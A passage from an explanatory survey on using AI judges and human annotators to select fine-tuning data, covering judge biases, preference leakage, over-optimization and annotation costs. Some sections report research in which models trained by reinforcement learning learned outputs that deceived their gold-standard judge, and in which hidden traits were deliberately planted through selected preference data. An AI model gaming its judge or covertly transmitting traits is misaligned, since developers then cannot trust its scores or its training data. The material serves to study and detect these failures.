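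*OpenThoughts* describes a training dataset whose developers stopped filtering out wrong answers after testing that step. For an early release of 114,000 examples, they checked answers against known solutions, ran tests on the code, and removed the answers that were wrong. The third release, with 1.2 million examples, has no answer filter. Instead, the developers chose the questions carefully and kept 16 answers to each. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this release scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 29.3% for the model trained on the early release. The result shows that a dataset can be good without an answer filter, but not that dropping the filter helped, because many other things changed between the two releases.

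### Selecting by written principles

Developers also use judges to shape a model's values and manner, where no program can check the answer. *Constitutional AI* established this approach in 2022. Anthropic used AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The judge received one of 16 principles at random for each AI comparison, because using a single wording made the results less robust.

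When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict and its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. The restricted probabilities still showed which response the judge preferred, but training no longer treated every verdict as nearly certain.

Choosing principles at random may not be the best approach. Li and colleagues generated 50 rules for a subject, had a model rate 300 examples by each one, and compared different sets of rules with the average ratings of five people. They measured how much the rules in a set overlapped:

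overlap = (1/r) × √( sum over all ordered pairs of different rules of c² )

Here r is the number of rules and c is the correlation between the scores that two rules give. The overlap is 0 for ten unrelated rules and 0.47 for ten rules that all correlate at 0.5. Sets of rules with less overlap came closer to the human ratings. Using too few or too many rules increased the error, and the researchers chose ten. A developer who writes a long list of principles may therefore be counting the same quality several times.

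OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) used a policy text to filter training examples. The researchers gave a model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. A judge that could also see the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept those that scored well. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the remaining examples, so that it would learn to recall the policy and reason from it unprompted. Next, they used the same kind of judge for reinforcement learning, but hid the model's reasoning from it to avoid training the model to write reasoning that merely looked good. Both stages affected the safety of the finished models, so the filter's contribution can't be determined from that safety alone.

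Character training uses a model's own rankings to train traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. In the method Anthropic described in June 2024, Claude writes possible user messages relevant to a trait, then several responses that fit its intended character. Claude ranks the responses by how well they fit, and Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings. Anthropic published no measurements of the effect.

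*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses preference pairs to train a model to take on a character. A teacher model answers with a written description of the character in its prompt, the student answers without one, and DPO trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer. The method needs no ranking because, as with the *Olmo 3* pairs, the way the two answers are produced determines which is the chosen one. The researchers tried this with 11 characters and found that the trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a system prompt.

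Filtering for safety has a drawback if it removes dangerous prompts along with bad answers. Tan and colleagues point out that a model that never sees unsafe text during training doesn't learn to steer away from it. In their pretraining experiments, they kept the unsafe beginnings of documents and used a judge to reward safe continuations. Their judge ran during training, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed dataset. A developer who selects for safety should keep the difficult prompts and look for good answers to them, sampling more candidates if necessary.

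### Whether the training carries over

A model trained on well-chosen examples may behave well only in situations that resemble them. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model on cases like those in a test of its behaviour, its score on that test improved, but separate audits showed no such improvement.

Training that was less similar to the test carried over better. The researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas where the person, not the AI, faces the choice. This cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

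These experiments compared kinds of training material, not ways of ranking candidates, so they don't show whether a better judge would have made the narrow training generalize. They do suggest that the choice of prompts and the reasons given in the answers can matter more than how closely the examples match the test. When the goal is safety or character, the fair test should therefore also include situations unlike the training prompts. If the developer in the running example selects answers that decline to help with fraud, the evaluation could test an agent that comes across a fraudulent invoice while doing something else.

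## How the judge's faults pass into the data

In the running example, the judge chooses 1,000 of 8,000 answers. If its mistakes are random, the chosen answers are worse than they could have been but share no particular flaw. If it keeps making the same mistake, that mistake becomes a pattern in the data, which the model learns during fine-tuning.

### How a slight preference adds up

Suppose the answers to each prompt average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and length has nothing to do with quality. The judge's scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.2 with length, which means that it picks the longer of two random answers about 56% of the time. The top score among eight candidates is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected length of the winner is

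200 + 0.2 × 1.42 × 50 = 214 words

A reader would probably not notice 14 extra words in one answer. But chance typically moves the average length of 1,000 answers by only about 1.6 words (50 / √1000), so the shift is about nine times that size. Adding more prompts reduces the chance variation but not the 14-word shift. In preference pairs built from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, the chosen answers average 214 words and the rejected ones 186, and DPO trains the model on that difference.

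Reinforcement learning provides the best evidence that random and consistent errors have different effects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, the programs and judges that accept or reject a model's answers. They found that random errors mostly slow learning. Such errors scale the training signal by

1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

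A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones leaves 70% of the signal. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions. With correct verdicts it reached 75.9%. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed. In another study, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing a particular keyword, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

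Selecting from a fixed set of candidates is safer than reinforcement learning in one respect. The judge can only favour flaws that some candidate already has, while a model trained by reinforcement learning can keep producing new flaws that the judge favours.

A trained judge can learn consistent errors from its human labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model stayed close to its normal accuracy after the researchers randomized 25% of its training labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors in a single direction, unlike random ones, carry over into the model. If annotators' working conditions raise their preference for one response from 50% to 53%, a well-fitted reward model will reproduce the 53%.

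### Length and style

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call equal. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the answers had the same content, but one used Markdown and the other plain prose. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

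| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting had the larger effect on four of the five judges. Two people who compared 30 of the formatted pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Data selected by one of these four judges will probably contain more headings and bullet points than data selected by people.

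Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect judges' choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the judges' choices with people's. The judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

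The reward models' training data partly explain their preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time, and a reward model can learn to rely on that pattern as a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

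Overall accuracy can hide these preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, a Skywork model, and warns that accuracy alone would not reveal such differences. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure that a developer can calculate from the audit's labelled pairs:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

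A judge that is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second has a bias of 20 percentage points, although its average accuracy of 70% looks acceptable.

The developer can also compare the chosen answers with random candidates for the same prompts, which needs no labels. If the chosen answers are longer or contain more lists, people can check whether those features made them better. Selection can also favor shorter answers. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that keep the answers to which a model assigns the highest probability. These methods kept answers averaging about 9,800 tokens and dropped ones averaging about 15,400.

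There are several ways to reduce length bias. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the reward model's training pairs by length and adds a length term to its loss, so that the score has less reason to reflect length. With a finished judge, a developer can correct the scores instead:

adjusted score = score − b × (length − average length for that prompt)

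Here b is how much the score rises per extra word among answers that people rated equally good. Estimating b from all answers would also remove credit that longer answers deserve. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, for example, picking the longest summary worked best. To check that a gain does not come from length alone, *reWordBench* (2025) repeats its comparison using only pairs of outputs that differ by at most three tokens.

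Biased examples also seem to be less useful as training data. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten clean, high-scoring answers raised the average score a GPT judge gave it from 8.06 to about 8.85. High-scoring answers with deliberately added biases produced much smaller gains.

### Favouring related models

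Some judges overrate their own outputs, a bias called self-preference. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves.

In the running example, all eight candidates come from one model, so the judge can't favour one model over another, though it may favour the candidates most like its own writing. Self-preference becomes a larger risk when a developer pools candidates from several models and one of them is also the judge. The developer can then compare how often each model's answers win under the judge's verdicts and under human verdicts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing the bias through the style of the answers and through the judge's post-training data.

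A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues named this bias in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models (the students) on each set of answers and had the three large models judge contests between the students.

The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. If a judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the first judge's rating is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each rating its own student.

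| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row shows that leakage does not always occur. In a follow-up with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage grew with the share of the training data that the judge had written.

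The experiment measured bias in evaluation, not in selection. Its result means that the evaluator in the final test of a fine-tuned model should also be unrelated to the model that wrote the training answers.

### Persuasive but wrong answers

A judge without a reference answer may approve a wrong answer because it looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou tested how this affects best-of-n selection. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself. Zhou ran the programs against hidden unit tests to check which ones worked.

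| Candidates per problem | Judge approves its choice | Choice passes the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 27% | 0.20 |
| 16 | 88% | 29% | 0.59 |

With 16 candidate programs, the judge nearly always accepted at least one, but the accepted program was hardly more likely to work. Approval rises so fast because each extra candidate is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong program. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong programs and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 16 wrong programs 99.7% of the time.

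In a related test, the judge accepted 88% of working programs and 45% of broken ones, so it was not guessing. But these rates combine programs for different problems. Either the judge could not tell working programs from broken ones for the same problem, or few problems had both kinds of candidates.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 0.38 on the same 16 candidates. The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B approved too few programs under a strict prompt, with a gap of −0.11, while its gap under a lenient prompt was 0.72.

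Zhou then had each judge commit to its own solution before assessing the candidate.

| Judge | Gap, judging directly | Gap, committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Making the judges commit to their own answers first narrowed the gap for the larger judge and widened it for the smaller one, whose solutions were mostly wrong. If a judge accepts only answers that match the one it reached independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its rate of false approvals therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, but that limit offers little protection when the judge is usually wrong.

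The method worked much better on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems. When Zhou told it to recompute each answer and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers from a model trained to produce answers it would accept. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. A developer can use this method where answers are easy to compare, such as numbers, but it doesn't extend directly to advice or essays.

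A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most the share of its answers that are wrong, which is ten points for a model that is right 90% of the time. Persuasive errors therefore do the most damage on hard prompts, where models make more mistakes and developers most need a good judge.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found a similar weakness in vision-language judges, which favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. At first, the wrong answer was the more informative one in 32% of the pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A developer can test for this weakness by including pairs in which the wrong answer has more detail.

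### Over-optimization

Sampling more candidates can make even a good judge choose worse answers, because rare flaws get more chances to appear. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a flaw that earns it the top score, although its true quality is three standard deviations below average. For all other candidates, the judge's scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 with true quality.

| Candidates per prompt | Winners with the flaw | Average true quality of winners, in standard deviations |
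|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.61 |
| 200 | 86.6% | −2.34 |

The judge's average score keeps rising as candidates are added, so a developer who watches only that score would choose 200 candidates per prompt. An audit of 200 prompts with eight candidates each would contain about 16 flawed answers. Nearly all of them would get the top score for their prompt, so reading the top-scoring answers is a good way to find such a flaw.

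Reinforcement learning can push a model much further toward a judge's mistakes. In March 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before giving a score. They then trained other models by reinforcement learning against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

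Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and adding rubrics or a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it.

Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold-standard judge too. But the researchers read the outputs and found that the models had learned to produce adversarial outputs, which won high scores by deceiving the judge. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way also won about 90% of its comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Several changes to the gold-standard judge's prompt did not stop the deception.

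The judges' agreement with the gold standard did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold-standard judge's scores fell for models trained with the non-reasoning judge, and models trained with the reasoning judge got high scores by deceiving it. Those high scores appeared only after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, so selecting once from an ordinary model's outputs is unlikely to run into the same problem.

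Selection can also spread a trait that the judge does not favour, if the trait usually accompanies better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers usually had an irrelevant trait. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 raised the share of selected answers with that trait from 20% to 60%.

### Hidden traits

Some traits can pass into a model through data that look harmless. In one of the original experiments on subliminal learning, researchers told a model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers often picked up the love of cats. In their summary of *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers warn that filtering bad behaviour out of training data may not be enough.

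A judge can transmit a trait without writing any of the data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 model write five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, and its score for a sequence was

log P(sequence | judge told it loves the animal) − log P(sequence | neutral instructions)

The researchers trained one model to favour the highest-scoring sequences and another to favour the lowest-scoring ones, then asked both to choose a favourite animal. After SFT, the models' preference for the judge's animal differed by 1.2 to 2.3 points. After DPO, the difference was about 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.4 for pandas.

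This judge expressed its preference unusually directly. When the researchers instead had it choose between two sequences by letter, as an ordinary pairwise judge does, the transfer was weak and inconsistent, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, planted traits in models by selecting from existing preference pairs. They calculated how much an instruction, such as "reply in Spanish", increased a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and kept the pairs with the largest increases. The original data contained no Spanish, but a model trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish.

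Their explanation resembles the length example. Most pairs are almost unrelated to the trait, but each leans slightly toward or away from it. Selecting many pairs that lean the same way combines their small effects into a strong one. The same selected data also had this effect on models from other families.

Other evidence suggests that the original form of subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied training with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The trait transferred best with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. These limits partly reflect the training settings, because the trait can transfer even when the whole model is trained if the learning rate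 is tuned and there is far more data.

Hidden traits can also pass through a judge's scores in reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals. They found clear transfer in 17, but the shifts were small, and they detected no shift when the judge came from another model family. An unrelated judge may therefore help, although Aden-Ali and colleagues' results show that it is not a complete defence.

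All these researchers planted the preference deliberately, so their results don't show how often a preference passes into the data by accident. A developer who has trained a matched random control can look for this by asking both models questions unrelated to the training prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more direct check, which searches for a written instruction that matches the data's hidden effect. It recovered instructions reflecting the planted traits from preference data selected by the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues.

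### Repeated rounds

Selection pressure accumulates when a developer selects again from the fine-tuned model's outputs. If the model reproduced the selected answers perfectly, the best of eight in the second round would match the best of 64 in the first, and the best of eight in the third would match the best of 512. In the over-optimization example, the flaw would rise from 1% of candidates to 7.7% of the selected data after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Real models reproduce their training data less exactly, but the total pressure can still become large even with few candidates per round.

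Repeated selection can also make the outputs less varied. Suppose half of the answers use one style and half another, and the judge prefers the first style in 56% of comparisons. If the answers keep varying as much in other respects, each round of best-of-8 selection multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by about 1.33. The first style's share rises to 57% after one round and 81% after five, even if both styles are equally good.

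Less variation also gives the judge less to choose from. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, the spread of quality among the winners is about 83% of that among ordinary candidates, so a model that learns to match the winners will gain less from the next round. A developer can detect this loss by measuring how similar the eight candidates for each prompt are before every round.

Mixing in unselected data limits the drift. If half the training examples in each round were random answers from the original model, the first style's share would settle at about 57% instead of continuing to rise. Restarting training from the original model each round helps less if the new examples still come from the latest model.

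Zhou tested repeated selection. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. On the full test set, approval of its answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou extended the experiment to five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly improve.

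Other judges also accepted the wrong answers more often. Gemma-3-12B's approval rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48% to 57%. A similar experiment with a Gemma model produced the same inflation in only three of five runs.

The results of Magistrali and colleagues were mixed. The table shows the difference between models trained toward the judge's preference and away from it.

| Animal | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
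|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

A second round strengthened the hidden preference with SFT but weakened it with DPO, so a fault does not always grow with repetition.

Changing the judge can stop the inflation. When Zhou selected answers by comparing them with the known correct ones, the model's accuracy rose by about three points, and the original judge's approval rate barely changed relative to that accuracy. When the judge instead solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer and accepted only answers that matched its own, it approved none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the test, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

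## Where human annotators supplement or replace the judge

A developer can pay people to rank the candidates, to provide examples that guide the judge, to label the pairs it is likely to get wrong, or to check the data it selected. These uses need very different numbers of labels, and the value of each depends on how reliable the labels are.

### How reliable human labels are

Two people who compare the same pair of outputs usually agree about two-thirds of the time. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports average agreement of 70% between annotators, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives 66% for experts who compared chatbot conversations. Annotators in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% elsewhere. People agree less on matters of taste. In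 *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

These rates put a rough limit on how accurate one annotator can be. If every annotator picks the better output with probability p, and their errors are independent, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 70% implies that each annotator is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 91% of the time. With agreement of 56%, the figures are 67% and 75%.

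A judge scores higher when its developer tests it against people's majority label instead of their individual labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that this change raised models' agreement with the human labels by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This affects a comparison in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where the model matched the human majority 72% of the time. The paper compares this with the 56% agreement between pairs of people. A fairer benchmark is the share of annotators who sided with the majority, which averaged 65%, so the model still comes out ahead but by a smaller margin.

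### When disagreement reflects different values

People's preferences are not always consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be about 11 points higher or lower.

Someone who has a fixed preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. So when two annotators agree on only two-thirds of comparisons, that is not evidence that their preferences differ.

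When annotators disagree, a developer can check whether they are choosing inconsistently or applying different standards by having them repeat about 100 comparisons a few days later. If they make the same choice as before 90% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time, they are probably applying different standards. A clearer guideline may fix this, for instance by stating whether a short answer should beat a thorough one. If the difference remains, extra votes will only show which preference is more common among the annotators. The developer then has to decide whose preference the model should learn, or leave those pairs out.

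*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format.

### What labels cost and when experts are needed

The Skywork annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. A team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Scheurer's annotators needed about a minute per comparison of short summaries, which is a reasonable figure for planning.

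Cheap labels may not be worth buying if annotators can't check what they read. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
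| Also a description of what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full protocol | 74.2 |

The gain from unaided labels could be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain with tools is much larger. Liu and colleagues also found that models with tools were more efficient and reliable than the study's annotators on mathematics and code, where the annotators often lacked expertise.

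Experts are most useful for questions that neither a search nor a program can answer. In one of the datasets Calderon and colleagues used, skilled annotators scored images of skin lesions. Models could replace them in judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer selecting medical advice might use an automated judge to check whether an answer is complete and pay a doctor to decide whether it is safe.

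### People rank all the candidates

Without a judge, people have to make every comparison in the running example. The table is based on one minute per comparison, the Skywork price range, and one random order for each pair.

| Method for 1,000 prompts with eight candidates | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one annotator per match | 7,000 | 117 | $700 to $4,900 |
| Knockout, three annotators per match | 21,000 | 350 | $2,100 to $14,700 |
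| All pairs, one annotator per pair | 28,000 | 467 | $2,800 to $19,600 |
| All pairs, three annotators per pair | 84,000 | 1,400 | $8,400 to $58,800 |

At the Skywork team's pace, 28,000 comparisons would take 9 to 14 weeks. A knockout tournament with one annotator per match would take about three weeks, but if annotators are right 82% of the time, it would find the best candidate for only 54% of prompts. Using three annotators per match would raise that to 76%.

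Annotators could instead read all eight answers and pick the best. At 200 words per answer and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the reading alone takes 111 hours, about as long as the quicker knockout. But choosing among several answers is harder than choosing between two, as Ziegler and colleagues found with only four outputs.

Ranking by hand makes sense for a small dataset whose quality matters a lot, such as 100 examples that set a model's tone. A knockout for a dataset of that size takes 700 comparisons, or about 12 hours for one person. Hand ranking also suits a developer who cannot yet describe a good answer, because the annotators' choices and comments can later become the judge's instructions. For 1,000 prompts, money spent on annotation usually achieves more if the developer also uses the labels to improve a judge.

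### A seed set guides the judge

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the most detailed public example of using a small set of human labels to guide a much larger set of machine labels. Its developers wanted to train reward models, so they relabelled existing preference pairs instead of choosing among new candidates, but both tasks use the same kind of vote.

The dataset contains 40 million pairs of responses from more than 40 public sources. Language models described each pair to be labeled, giving its task category, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good response needed, and a guideline for choosing between the two. In a check of 500 descriptions, people accepted the category 96% of the time and the objectivity label 87% of the time.

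Annotators then verified a varied set of pairs under a written protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Their verdicts became the gold labels. Verdicts from language models, which the paper calls silver labels, provided the training data. The developers repeated the following steps for eight rounds:

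1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, look up similar pairs that nobody has checked. Take eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. If it was right with probability p, take 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
3. For each new pair, find similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them in the judging prompt as worked examples.
4. Have several strong language models judge the pair, with the two responses in random order. Combine repeated votes from each model first, then merge the results across models.
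5. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new model labels to the silver set.

The second step adds more new pairs where the reward model is less likely to be right. It adds one new pair for a gold pair that the model gets right with probability 0.9, and four for a gold pair at 0.6.

The eight rounds produced about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the developers used no new human labels. They trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best earlier reward model or the language-model judges. They also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs. People who checked a random sample agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. The curated set contained 26 million pairs.

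Human guidance greatly improved the reward models. After eight rounds, models trained on data filtered with human guidance averaged 79.0. The average was 74.2 when a reward model and language models filtered the same pairs without human examples, and 72.2 with unfiltered data. Adding pairs with reversed labels raised the guided score to 83.0 but barely changed the unguided score.

The developers also relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

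| Who labelled the pairs | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The table shows how closely each group matched the gold labels, which doesn't establish that guided models judge better than people. People with tools and a detailed guideline produced those labels. The models received nearly the same guideline, along with gold labels for similar pairs, while the people in the second row worked without the models' help. If the labelling protocol favours long answers, a judge that also favours them will score well.

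For objective preferences, the result probably reflects accuracy in part, because searching for a fact or running code helps get the label right. For subjective ones, the gap between 84% and 76% may only mean that the models followed the guideline more consistently. The developers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators could not decide, so agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of pairs.

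Labels from people outside the project are better evidence. On 16,000 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model agreed with the users 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o. This supports the method as a whole, though it tests the finished reward model, not the guided judges in the table.

In the running example, the developer could have people label 2,000 pairs, set 500 aside for testing, and retrieve examples from the other 1,500. Liu and colleagues use illustrative prices of $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a machine label guided by retrieved examples. At those prices, the 2,000 human labels cost $1,000 and machine labels for all 28,000 pairs cost $1,400, while human labels for all the pairs would cost $14,000. The test pairs should use different prompts from the retrieved ones, because giving the judge the answer to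 a nearly identical pair would inflate its test score.

### Hard cases go to people

A seed set improves the judge everywhere at once. The developer can also leave most verdicts to the judge and pay people to label only the pairs where it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those pairs with a reward model:

1. A general language model labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, then subtracts the rejected output's score from the chosen output's score for each pair.
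3. The developer sorts the pairs by this difference. If it is large and positive, the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data and is probably right. If it is small or negative, the label conflicts with that pattern or the pair shows no clear pattern.
4. The developer reverses the labels at the very bottom of the list automatically, and people label the pairs just above them.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, and repeats the process.

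The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. Human labels covered only 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second. On held-out pairs, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% for HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% for TL;DR. The researchers then used the resulting reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained language models on the relabeled data with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's outputs to those of the SFT model.

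| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs to send to human annotators clearly helped on HH-RLHF, where it beat human labelling of the same number of randomly chosen pairs by 5.6 points. It beat full human labelling by only about two points, a lead Xu and colleagues attribute to noise in the human labels, which the reward model partly smooths out.

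The human labels had little effect unless the researchers also repeated them in the training data and left out doubtful machine labels, because a few corrections are easily lost among thousands of uncorrected errors. In a smaller experiment on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds with both steps. It reached only 75.8% without either step, and 75.7% with no human labels at all.

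The datasets may also have been unusually favourable. If annotators agree 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor would match a single person's label only about 82% of the time. The reward models reached 91.8% and 89.6% after the full datasets were relabelled, so these labels must have been more consistent than 70% agreement would imply. With noisier labels, people would probably have to label more than 6% of the pairs.

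In the running example, 6% of the 28,000 pairs is 1,680 comparisons, which would take annotators 28 hours. But 6% may be too small a share of a dataset this size, since a reward model needs a minimum number of labels however small the dataset is.

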